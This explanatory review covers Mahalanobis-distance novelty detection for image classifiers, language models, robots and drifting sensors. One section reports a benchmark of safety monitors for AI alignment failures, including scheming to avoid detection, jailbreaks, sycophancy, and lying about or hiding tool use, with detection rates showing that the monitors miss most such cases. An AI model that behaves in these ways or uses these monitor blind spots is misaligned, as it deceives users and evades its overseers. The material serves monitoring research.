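Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't solve the underlying problem, because a feature-based detector tests whether an input has unusual features, not whether it comes from a different distribution. A classifier learns features that help separate the known classes, and a novel input may differ from those classes only in ways these features don't capture.

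They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. Cats were the only animals, so the network could recognise them without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they used pictures of dogs as the novel inputs, the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54. No other distance could have done much better, because the features lacked most of the information needed to tell dogs from cats.

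Li and colleagues estimated how much information larger networks keep by training a linear classifier on labeled features of both normal and novel images, an advantage no ordinary detector has. The classifier still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from a difficult collection of photographs of other classes. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a curved boundary can separate some inputs that a linear one can't, but the error is a reasonable estimate of how much the features overlap.

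The detector can also fail to use relevant information that the features contain. Computing the Mahalanobis distance from only the leading directions of variation, with their number chosen using novel images, raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best number for one kind of novelty worsened detection of textures and nature photographs, so a designer can't choose it from normal data. Neither the relative distance nor a leading method that combines features with class scores closed the gap.

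Another experiment shows that a density that fits normal data better can detect novel inputs worse, which suggests that the quality of the fit isn't the main issue. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian for each ImageNet class to the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with a fixed one that treats all directions alike. The model fitted normal data worse and worse, but it detected novel images better and better. The result concerns only one network, and Müller and Hein's normalisation improved both the fit and the detection, so a poor fit is not generally an advantage.

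Further training can improve classification but worsen detection with the ordinary distance. In Ren and colleagues' experiment with bacterial DNA, the classifier's accuracy on new sequences from known classes rose from 82% to 86% late in training, while the AUROC of the ordinary distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. Detection with the relative distance improved over the same period, so the features must still have contained useful information that irrelevant variation obscured in the ordinary distance.

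Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a training penalty that pulls the features of each class closer to their mean. Classification improved, but the average AUROC for detecting novel inputs fell from 0.948 to 0.937. This is some evidence against methods that rely on tightly clustered classes, but the difference is small, and Ray trained part of the detector on house numbers, which were also one of the three test collections.

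### Confidence and outlier examples have similar limits

Softmax and energy scores have the same problem, because the network computes class scores from the same features. They also reflect doubt about the label, which is different from novelty. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so their label is ambiguous even though they are normal. Li and colleagues found that such scores separated these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident about novel close-ups of striped textures as about normal images.

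One proposed remedy, outlier exposure, adds outlier images to the training data and penalises the network for being confident about them. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, as in a noisy picture of a cat.

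Another remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. The researchers taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra class works if the designer can predict roughly what novel inputs will look like, and in that case an ordinary classifier would often be enough.

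### Can broader training recover the missing features?

The best reply to this criticism is that a detector can use features learned from more than the known classes. A network that has learned to recognise hundreds of animals needs features that separate cats from dogs, even if the current task only involves cats. Li and colleagues concede that training on many classes beforehand generally improves detection, but they add that progress is slow. With one of the largest networks they tested, trained on images from across the internet, their linear classifier still had an error of more than 5% on the difficult ImageNet comparison, and the best practical detector did worse.

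Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, take this reply further by not training a classifier at all. They use three large networks trained to match images with captions, and fit the class means and shared covariance to the features of the normal data. Many of these general features hardly vary within a task. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it magnifies tiny fluctuations in such directions. They therefore keep only the directions that account for 95% or 99% of the variance, and use normal data to choose between the two.

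With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.87 for similar novelties and at least 0.95 for dissimilar ones. In Kim and Yoon's tests, the ordinary distance on a small classifier trained only on CIFAR-100 averaged 0.67 over both kinds. On the same large networks, the ordinary distance did almost as well as the reduced one, so nearly all of the improvement came from the features.

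But these networks had probably been trained on most of the "novel" classes, so only the Gaussians were fitted without them. General features also don't guarantee good detection. With ImageNet as the normal data, the AUROC for novel inputs similar to it was only between 0.66 and 0.76, and the best score on ImageNet classifiers averaged 0.80.

A test with microscope images of breast cancer cells is more convincing, because the networks had learned little about the subject. When Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested them on matching each image to one of three captions, the networks chose correctly only 22% to 31% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet Gaussians fitted to their features had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.89 for similar images and above 0.99 for different kinds of cell image. The similar images came from other parts of the same collection, so the detector may have responded partly to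 differences in how laboratories prepared and scanned the tissue. For a classifier that has only worked with one laboratory's images, such a difference could justify an alarm, or the classifier could still handle the images correctly.

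## Does the method work on language models and robots?

Gaussians fitted to a network's features can also monitor language models and robots. They are quite good at detecting text from outside a narrow task, such as summarising news, but much less reliable at detecting harmful behaviour, because harmful responses can have ordinary features and unusual inputs are often harmless.

### What is normal for a language model?

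Normal data is hard to choose for a general-purpose language model. The training text, the obvious choice, covers almost every subject, so hardly anything a user types would be novel. Developers may also keep the text secret. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) adds that such models go through several phases of training, which makes it unclear what distribution should define normal.

Researchers usually define normal data as the inputs of one task or one deployment. For a model that summarises BBC articles, a recipe is novel even if the model read thousands of recipes earlier in training. An alarm then means that the input is outside the task, but the model may still handle it well.

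### When averaging hides a novelty

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes features for each one. Texts vary in length, but a Gaussian needs the same number of measurements for every text, so in 2023 Ren and colleagues proposed averaging each feature over all the tokens in a text. They fitted a single Gaussian to the averages of the training texts, since summaries and translations have no classes, and used the squared Mahalanobis distance as the novelty score. If the score is too high, the system can decline to answer.

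Hofmann and colleagues describe a failure that such a detector might prevent. When given CNN articles, a model trained on BBC articles often output "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary.

However, averaging can hide a novelty completely. In a toy example by Hofmann and colleagues, every text has two tokens with two features each. In normal texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. In novel texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each novel token is about 20 standard deviations from the nearest normal cluster. But both kinds of text have averages near (0, 0) with the same spread, so no score based on the average can separate them.

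Their method, AP-OOD, uses weighted averages instead. For a direction w, token z_s gets the weight

a_s = e^(β w·z_s) / Σ_r e^(β w·z_r)

so tokens that point along w count most. The method computes w·(weighted average) for the new text and for all the normal tokens together, and squares the difference. It learns many such directions from normal texts and adds up the squares. If β is zero, every token has the same weight, and with as many directions as features the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

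Suppose w = (1, 1) and β = 1 in the toy example. The two tokens of a normal text have w·z values of 2 and −2, so the first gets 98% of the weight and the weighted average is 1.93. Both tokens of a novel text have a value of 0, so their average is 0. The squared difference is about 3.7 for the novel text and close to 0 for the normal text.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a summarisation model trained on BBC articles, using features of the input text and no examples of novel inputs.

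| Novel texts | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: FPR95 | AP-OOD: AUROC | AP-OOD: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.69 | 92% | 0.97 | 13% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.86 | 64% | 0.99 | 6% |
| Reddit posts | 0.99 | 2% | above 0.99 | 0% |
| Casual dialogues | above 0.99 | 0.2% | above 0.99 | 0% |

The plain average was good enough for Reddit posts and dialogues, which differ from news in most of their sentences. Learned weights mattered for articles from other news organisations.

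Novel texts were much harder to detect in translation from English to French. On eight collections of novel texts, including medical and legal ones, the average AUROC was 0.77 for AP-OOD and 0.71 for the Mahalanobis distance, using the features of the translations. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal texts, AP-OOD missed 70% of the novel ones.

Perplexity is a simpler score that requires no Gaussian and is high when the model gives a text's tokens low probabilities on average. The perplexity of the model's own output had an AUROC of 0.72 for translations but averaged only 0.64 for summaries, and it was worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to an article having many good summaries, while a sentence has few good translations. A summary's low probability therefore need not indicate a problem.

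### Can the distance reveal harmful behaviour?

A safety monitor has a harder task, because it has to detect harmful conversations of kinds its developers did not foresee. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD to test this. Commercial monitors have already been trained on huge safety datasets, so failures that are new to them are hard to find. The researchers therefore trained their own monitors on 85,164 conversations and left out seven kinds of failure.

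Each monitor includes a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's features for safe conversations and combined the two scores:

score = guard score + λ × Mahalanobis distance

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. No example of the seven new failures influenced these choices, although the guard model and the choice of λ required other unsafe examples.

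The table shows detection rates for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. One version replaces the distance with the perplexity computed by a model trained on safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard alone | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| Extreme flattery (sycophancy) | 50% | 59% | 54% |
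| Jailbreaks, which trick a model into harmful answers | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37% | 46% | 48% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Average of the seven | 31% | 36% | 38% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 39% for the guard alone and 45% with the Mahalanobis distance, but those include familiar unsafe conversations, of which each monitor caught about 91%. When those conversations are excluded, adding the distance improved the average by 3 to 9 percentage points across six language models, and it helped more than perplexity on five of the six. Using both scores with a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked slightly better than using a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The researchers did not report results for the distance without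 a guard model, so its own detection rate is unknown.

All three monitors missed nearly all of the insecure code and the lies about tools. Flagging conversations at random would catch 1% of them at this threshold, so the distance was only slightly better than chance on insecure code, and perplexity was worse.

Perplexity performs poorly partly because it averages over all tokens. In one test conversation, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Only a few tokens are unusual, and the rest of the conversation dilutes them. Averaging also made the Mahalanobis distance less effective. When Feng and colleagues averaged the guard model's features over all tokens, the monitor detected 32% of the new failures, barely more than the guard alone. The 38% in the table comes from using the features of the last token, which the guard model uses for its own decision.

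The benefit also depends on how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. In Feng and colleagues' averages, which include the familiar unsafe conversations, adding the distance raised detection by about 12 points at a 2% false-alarm rate but only about one point at 0.5%.

A more flexible density model may not solve this. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes several detectors for models that researchers deliberately trained to behave oddly in some contexts. The detectors include a normalizing flow and Mahalanobis distances computed from each layer's features on trusted inputs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that such detectors did not reliably catch the behaviour of a Llama model that was "unambiguously quirky". A flow performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance.

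### Unusual but harmless, harmful but ordinary

Feng and colleagues also tested the monitors on unusual but harmless conversations by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4%, at a threshold that flagged only 1% of familiar safe conversations. With perplexity added instead, it flagged 10.9%.

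Adding only 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian reduced the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% and left the average detection rate unchanged. To make this fix, someone first has to notice the false alarms and check that the conversations are safe.

In the sycophancy test, by contrast, the prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, and only the assistant's final response is unlike the training data. In one conversation, a user claims to have murdered 13 people and the assistant praises the user's boldness. A density model of the prompts could not detect this difference. Even with the response included, the guard model and Mahalanobis distance together missed 46% of the sycophantic conversations.

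Feng and colleagues examined the features of a larger guard model to learn why the distance helps more with some failures than others. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and sycophantic conversations fell close to that line. A network can give different inputs similar features if its training never required it to tell them apart, as with the cats and dogs in the image experiment.

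### Foreseeing when a robot will fail

Normal data is easier to define for a robot that performs one task, because engineers have recordings of people demonstrating it. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) monitor vision-language-action models, which plan a short sequence of movements from camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction.

The network computes a separate set of features, or token, for each movement in the plan. The researchers fit one Gaussian per position in the sequence, using the demonstrations, and take the largest distance:

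score = max_s D_s(x)²

Taking the maximum prevents ordinary tokens from hiding an unusual one. Using a separate Gaussian for each position also matters, because planning the next movement requires different features from planning a later one. With a single Gaussian for all positions, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when some threshold catches every failure without false alarms, fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on a kitchen task.

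The models generate movements by refining random noise, so the features would normally vary even if the scene stayed the same. Seligmann and colleagues avoid this by computing the score from the same noise every time.

VLA-FAIL also checks whether successive plans agree. The robot carries out only the first part of each plan before making another, so the plans overlap. A large, persistent disagreement suggests the robot is about to fail. The system raises an alarm if either the distance or the disagreement exceeds its own threshold.

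Conformal calibration sets both thresholds without examples of failure, and each stays constant throughout an attempt. Some other robot monitors vary the threshold with the time elapsed. Seligmann and colleagues rejected this because their attempts vary greatly in length, so ten seconds in, one robot may be nearly finished while another has barely begun. Using two thresholds raises the false-alarm rate. If each flags 5% of successful attempts, together they can flag up to 10%.

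The researchers tested the system on six real tasks with two models, X-VLA and π₀.₅, using about 80 attempts per task for each model. The combined system's area under the precision–recall curve averaged 0.94 with X-VLA and 0.77 with π₀.₅. They emphasise that only the combination works well across tasks, but with π₀.₅ the disagreement score alone averaged higher, at 0.83. The distance was more useful when the robot kept retrying the same movement, because its plans could then agree with one another while the task was failing.

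The researchers measure how early each detector warns by averaging the time of its first alarm over all failed attempts, where 0 is the start of an attempt, 1 is the end, and a missed failure counts as 1. They then compute the area under the curve of this average against precision (the share of alarms that are correct), from the robot's failure rate to 100%. On a drawer task with X-VLA, the area was 0.19 for the distance and 0.33 for the disagreement score, so the distance generally warned earlier.

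The area depends on how often the robot fails as well as how early the alarm comes, so an area of 0.19 does not mean that the alarm comes 19% of the way through an attempt. If a detector always needs half an attempt to detect a failure, its area is 0.4 for a robot that fails 20% of the time and 0.1 for one that fails 80% of the time. Engineers can use the area to compare detectors on the same task, but not to work out how many seconds are left to intervene.

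Seligmann and colleagues caution that an unusual state doesn't always lead to failure. Their system can also miss failures in which a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans may both look normal.

### Calibrating on whole videos

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) measure warning times in seconds in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*. Their robot reads gauges in an office and on an industrial site. If something partly hides the needle, the robot may report a wrong reading, even though it has encountered this problem before. Glare may be new to the robot, but it is less dangerous in their setting because the robot then reports no reading.

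The researchers therefore use two models that predict the next video frame, one trained on successful inspections and the other on known failures. They label a video that fits only one model as a success or a known failure accordingly, and a video that fits neither as an anomaly.

Successive frames are strongly correlated, so the researchers use only the highest score from each video. They calibrate the thresholds, which stay constant over time, on 45 successful and 37 failed videos. The table shows how many test videos the system classified correctly when the score was the error in predicting the next frame's features.

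| Share of calibration videos within the threshold | Successes | Known failures | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| 95% | 76% | 89% | 77% |
| 100% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Looser thresholds let more videos fit both models, so the system could no longer tell the classes apart. Setting each threshold at the highest calibration score made the system almost useless.

The Mahalanobis distance apparently did better, detecting every anomaly at all three settings. However, its published accuracy on successes and known failures was exactly 90%, 95% and 100%, the same as the calibration shares. Neither 90% nor 95% is possible with the 45 successful and 37 failed test videos the paper describes, so these figures may come from other data. Ho and colleagues warn that the distance overfitted the calibration videos and could flag valid inspections just because they looked different.

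At the 95% setting, classifications based on prediction error came an average of 1.8 to 3.5 seconds earlier than a human observer could make them, in videos lasting about ten seconds. In the demonstration on a real robot, though, each classification took about three minutes, mainly because the robot had to send its images to another computer.

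## What happens to a fixed threshold when normal conditions change?

A fixed threshold keeps its intended false-alarm rate only while new normal inputs resemble the calibration data. The pump's normal bearing temperatures have a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, so a 1% false-alarm rate puts the limits 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, at 54.8 and 65.2 °C. If normal readings rise by 2 °C, the upper limit is only 1.58 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false-alarm rate rises to 5.8%. At one reading a minute, that means 83 false alarms a day instead of 14. A rise of 4 °C gives a rate of 28%.

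The cause matters, because a hot summer and an ageing thermometer can produce the same rise but need different remedies.

**Sensor drift.** Suppose the thermometer starts to read 2 °C too low. The false-alarm rate is again 5.8%, but a worn bearing at 67 °C now registers as 65 °C, so the detection rate falls from 82% to 47%. The engineer should correct the readings and leave the threshold unchanged.

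A density model of adult patients would raise false alarms on newborns from the first day, even though neither group's normal heart rate has drifted. A healthy newborn's heart often beats more than 128 times a minute, which scores the maximum three points in Oxford's table for adults.

Even when the machine is healthy and the sensor is accurate, the machine may operate under a load or lighting that the normal data doesn't cover. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) cites MVTec AD 2, a benchmark of factory images, as an example of how fixed thresholds can fail when imaging conditions change.

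**Unnoticed abnormal cases in the normal data.** These usually push the threshold up, at the cost of missed novelties.

### How much do a few abnormal cases matter?

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* measured this effect with CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal data and six collections of novel images. The target false-alarm rate was 1%. The table shows the actual rate and, in brackets, the number of detections relative to the number obtained with the uncleaned calibration set.

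| Calibration set | 1% abnormal | 3% abnormal | 5% abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 0.8% (1.00) | 0.5% (1.00) | 0.4% (1.00) |
| Highest scores removed unchecked | 1.7% (1.66) | 2.7% (2.79) | 3.6% (4.16) |
| 50 highest scores checked by a person | 1.0% (1.17) | 1.0% (1.52) | 0.8% (1.79) |
| All abnormal images removed | 1.0% (1.17) | 1.0% (1.55) | 0.9% (1.96) |

With 5% contamination, the detector found about half as many novel images as with a clean calibration set. Removing the highest scores without checking them overcorrects, because some belong to unusual normal images. Checking 50 images recovered most of the lost detections without exceeding the target. Checking 50 random images and calibrating on those alone gave no detections, because 50 scores can't produce a p-value as low as 1%.

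Barkan and Averbuch, in *Robust Subspace Mixture Models for Anomaly Detection in High Dimensions*, deal with contamination when fitting the density. They first fit a mixture of Student's t distributions, whose heavy tails can accommodate a few outliers without stretching a whole component, and then derive a Gaussian mixture from it.

### Finding the date of a sensor change

During the emergency-department study by Clifton and colleagues, someone switched a setting on the ear thermometers, which added a small offset to later readings. Because a change of 1 to 2 °C can be an important sign of illness, such offsets can make healthy patients look abnormal and ill patients look normal.

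The researchers knew about the switch but not its date, so they used a Bayesian change-point test to find it. The test assumes that N readings follow a Gaussian with one mean up to reading m and another mean afterwards, with the same spread throughout. The probability that the change came after reading m is proportional to

Q(m)^(1 − N/2) / √[m(N − m)]

Here Q(m) is the sum of squared differences between each reading and the mean of its segment. It is smallest when the split separates the two levels cleanly.

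For example, splitting the readings 36.8, 37.0, 36.9, 37.4, 37.6 and 37.5 °C after the third gives Q = 0.04, and splitting them after the fourth gives Q = 0.21. With N = 6, the formula gives a probability of 93% that the change came after the third reading and 3% that it came after the fourth.

On about two years of hospital temperature readings, the test placed the change after 15 months. A temporary dip at 12 to 13 months did not distort the result, because the formula allows for only one lasting change. An engineer could then correct the later readings by the difference between the means before and after the change.

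The formula always returns a date for the change, even if nothing changed. Deciding whether there was a change requires a separate comparison with a model that has none. The test also needs readings from after the change, and it can't distinguish a switched setting from a lasting change in the patients. Clifton and colleagues could largely discount differences between individuals because the series covered many patients over a long period, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a monitor attached to one patient.

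### Refitting on recent data

The simplest remedy for changing conditions is to refit the model or recalibrate the threshold at regular intervals. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration* recommends watching for shifts and recalibrating when necessary, using calibration data that represent the future normal population. Each recalibration needs new normal data. With 150 independent images, even setting the threshold at their highest score gives only 78% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

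Someone also has to check that the recent data are normal. Suppose the pump's bearing wears slowly and warms by 0.5 °C a month. After 14 months it is at 67 °C, and the original limits flag 82% of its readings. If an engineer instead recentres the limits each month on the previous month's mean, each month's readings average only a quarter of a standard deviation above the centre, so the monitor flags just 1.2% of them even as the bearing wears out.

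A cap on the total movement can prevent this. If the engineer allows the centre to move by at most 2 °C from its original position, the limits stop following the bearing after about four months. But the centre would also reach the cap if the pump had permanently switched to a heavier load, so someone would have to find out whether the bearing or the load was the cause.

### Adapting the model to one patient

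A new patient, like a new engine, has no past data from which to build an individual model. In *Toward a Personalized Real-Time Diagnosis in Neonatal Seizure Detection*, Temko, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) start with a general detector and adapt it during the recording. They tested it on 817 hours of EEG from 18 newborns, which included 1,389 seizures.

Their system isn't a pure novelty detector, because it also learns from labelled seizures in other babies. It combines a support vector machine that never changes with two Gaussian mixtures, one for seizures and one for other brain activity. The support vector machine estimates the probability that each new stretch of EEG is a seizure, and the system uses these estimates in place of a doctor's labels to adapt the mixtures. In its basic form, the update for the mean of each component is

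new mean = a × old mean + (1 − a) × mean of the new data

The mean of the new data gives more weight to examples that fit the component well. The full method also gives more weight to examples that the support vector machine classifies with high confidence. The original model always keeps the largest weight.

After seven hours of adaptation, the detection rate rose from 63% to 70% with false detections held at 0.2 an hour. With the detection rate held at 70%, false detections fell from 0.4 to 0.2 an hour. A measure of accuracy at low false-alarm rates improved significantly for eight babies, worsened significantly for two and did not change significantly for the other eight.

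The evaluation slightly favours the adapted models, because the researchers used each one to score the whole recording, including the hours it had already learned from. The improvement levelled off after about six hours. As the mixtures learned from the support vector machine, they became more like it and picked up its mistakes. If the support vector machine labels an unusual seizure as ordinary activity with high confidence, the mixture for ordinary activity moves towards that seizure. A few minutes of labels from a specialist gave better results than hours of automatic ones.

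Barkan and Averbuch use a similar update but let the amount of new data determine its weight. When a component receives n new examples, they contribute a share n / (n + ζ) of its new mean, where ζ is a constant. With ζ = 100, 900 new examples contribute 90% of the mean, while ten contribute about 9%. This keeps a few readings from redefining a rare operating mode, but it doesn't protect against a long-lasting fault, which supplies many examples.

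### Mixtures that forget

SmartSifter, a detector from the Japanese company NEC, updates its model with every input. It uses a histogram for categories, such as the type of network service, and a Gaussian mixture for continuous measurements (Yamanishi, Takeuchi and Maruyama, 2005, *Data Mining for Security*). The score is the usual −log p(x), but older data gradually have less influence on p(x). In the simplest form of this weighting, each update multiplies the weight of all earlier data by 1 − r. With r = 0.001, a reading loses about 63% of its weight after 1,000 more readings.

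In a test on 500,000 network records, of which about 1,700 were intrusions, the 5% of records that SmartSifter scored highest included 80% of the intrusions. An analyst who checked those 25,000 records would find about 1,360 intrusions, and roughly 95% of the checks would be false alarms. The experiment compared SmartSifter with another adaptive detector rather than with a fixed mixture, so it doesn't show how much forgetting old data helped.

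A model that gradually forgets old data can come to treat even a sudden fault as normal if nobody responds. Suppose the pump's bearing jumps to 67 °C and stays there, and the model updates its mean with r = 0.001 but keeps its original spread. It flags 82% of readings at first, 10% after 1,000 readings and 2% after 2,000. A smaller r delays this but also prolongs the false alarms after a harmless change.

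One precaution is to leave suspicious readings out of the update. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) describes a machine monitor with a separate adaptive threshold for each operating condition. Only scores below a second limit, which is no higher than the alarm limit, can update the threshold. The threshold therefore follows gradual drift, while large jumps remain detectable. This would stop the model from learning the bearing's sudden jump as normal, but it would still learn slow wear. And if a harmless change is large enough, such as a switched thermometer setting, the monitor will exclude it too and the false alarms will continue.

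### Letting the threshold follow the alarm rate

Another approach keeps the density model fixed and adjusts only the threshold. After each reading, a quantile tracker changes κ by

η × (flag − α)

where flag is 1 if the system flagged the reading and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate and η is a step size. With α = 1% and η = 0.05, each alarm raises κ by 0.0495 and each reading without one lowers it by 0.0005. The threshold settles where one reading in 100 raises an alarm.

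Adding up the changes over L readings gives an exact result:

alarm rate − α = (final κ − initial κ) / (ηL)

The alarm rate therefore approaches its target as long as κ doesn't keep moving far, whatever happens to the inputs. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) points out that this holds regardless of why the scores changed, so the mechanism that adjusts to harmless drift also adjusts to a fault that resembles it.

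For the pump, the original threshold is κ = 4.9. Once the bearing has worn and runs at 67 °C, the threshold must be about 18.6 to flag only 1% of readings. The tracker raises κ by the difference, 13.7, producing about 273 extra alarms in the process. If the wear takes a year, with one reading a minute, the monitor gives about 5,530 alarms instead of 5,256. The alarm rate is 1.05% instead of 1%, so the operator has no reason to suspect anything.

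Under stable conditions, the alarm rate is also unusually steady. *The Price of Self-Calibration* shows that the rate's random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/L, rather than the usual 1/√L. An alarm rate very close to target is therefore evidence that the tracker works, but not that the machine is healthy. Recording the threshold is more informative, because a rise from 4.9 to 18.6 is obvious in the record. The paper also cites experiments on reinforcement-learning agents whose observations drifted continuously. The detectors treated slow enough drift as normal variation, and fragile agents failed before any detector raised an alarm.

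### Asking experts to label inputs

Human labels can show whether the detector is missing novelties, which recent scores alone can't. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system that sends an expert every flagged input and a random sample of the accepted ones. If the sample includes one accepted input in five, each novelty found in it counts five times in the estimate of the share of novelties missed. The system then chooses the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping a cautious upper estimate of this share below 5%.

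Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, also use the labels to train a new score. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, fixed thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images missed between 32% and 91% of novel ones, depending on the score and the collection of novel images. Adjusting the threshold, with or without training a new score, kept the share of novel images missed below 5% while the kind of novelty stayed the same. When the initial score was the energy score, the share of normal images accepted was over 40% higher with a newly trained score than with threshold adjustment alone.

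The expert has to label many inputs. In the main experiments, a fifth of the inputs were novel. If the detector accepts 90% of normal images and misses 5% of novel ones, the expert still labels about 42% of all inputs. At the start, the system accepts nothing until it has enough novel examples. The formula in Yamada and colleagues' experiments requires about 800 of them if we allow a 5% chance of error. To find that many, the expert would have to check about 4,000 inputs if one in five is novel, or about 800,000 if one in a thousand is.

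Halfway through some experiments, the researchers switched to novel images that looked more like the normal ones. The share of novel images missed temporarily rose above 5%, and it rose further when the score was specialised for the earlier novel images. Using only recent labels speeds up recovery, but the smaller sample requires a stricter threshold, which causes more false alarms.

The experiments changed only the novel images. If the normal data drift instead, the limit on missed novelties can still hold, but the expert receives more false alarms. The researchers also assume that the expert's labels are correct, but an expert can miss slow deterioration. Someone who compares each bearing reading with last month's will call it normal, just as the refitted model does.

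### Do adaptive thresholds perform better?

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports that, at a detection rate of 95%, an adaptive monitor of AI agents had a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for static thresholds. A detector that used only the Mahalanobis distance had a false-alarm rate of 10.4%, so much of the improvement may come from considering the measurements together. The comparison also doesn't show how thresholds chosen in advance would have performed, because matching the detection rates requires labelled anomalies.

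*Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) compares a fixed threshold with one that adjusts based on earlier alarms to limit the share of alarms that are false. The fixed threshold sometimes exceeded this limit, especially when anomalies were rare, but it could also detect a larger share of the anomalies. The adaptive threshold stayed within the limit by becoming stricter when anomalies were rare.

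### The case for leaving the threshold fixed

A fixed threshold makes changes visible. If the pump's normal readings shift by one standard deviation, the extra alarms can prompt an engineer to investigate within a day. The alarms don't show whether the bearing, the thermometer or the weather caused the shift, but the monitor doesn't automatically treat it as harmless.

A fixed threshold is also easier to test and audit. A hospital can measure its false-alarm and detection rates on stored recordings, and the same reading will get the same decision next year. An adaptive monitor's decision depends on everything it has received since installation, so two monitors that started out identical may reach different decisions about the same patient. An investigator would need the complete history of updates to reconstruct a missed alarm. Clifton and colleagues add that hospitals already accept models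 based on a whole population, since ordinary early warning scores work that way.

A system can also keep its model fixed but rely on it less when inputs are unusual. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) blends a network's prediction with a cautious fallback, such as the average prediction on the training data. The fallback's weight grows with the input's Mahalanobis distance, at a rate learned from held-out normal data. This avoids a sudden switch at a threshold, but someone has to choose a sensible fallback, and a drifting sensor can still make the system give good predictions too little weight.

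A 2022 amendment to US law lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. A plan can cover adapting the device to a particular hospital or patient. A manufacturer could therefore recalibrate a threshold on new data within agreed limits, if each version passes the agreed tests.

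Aviation guidance is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that stay frozen after approval.
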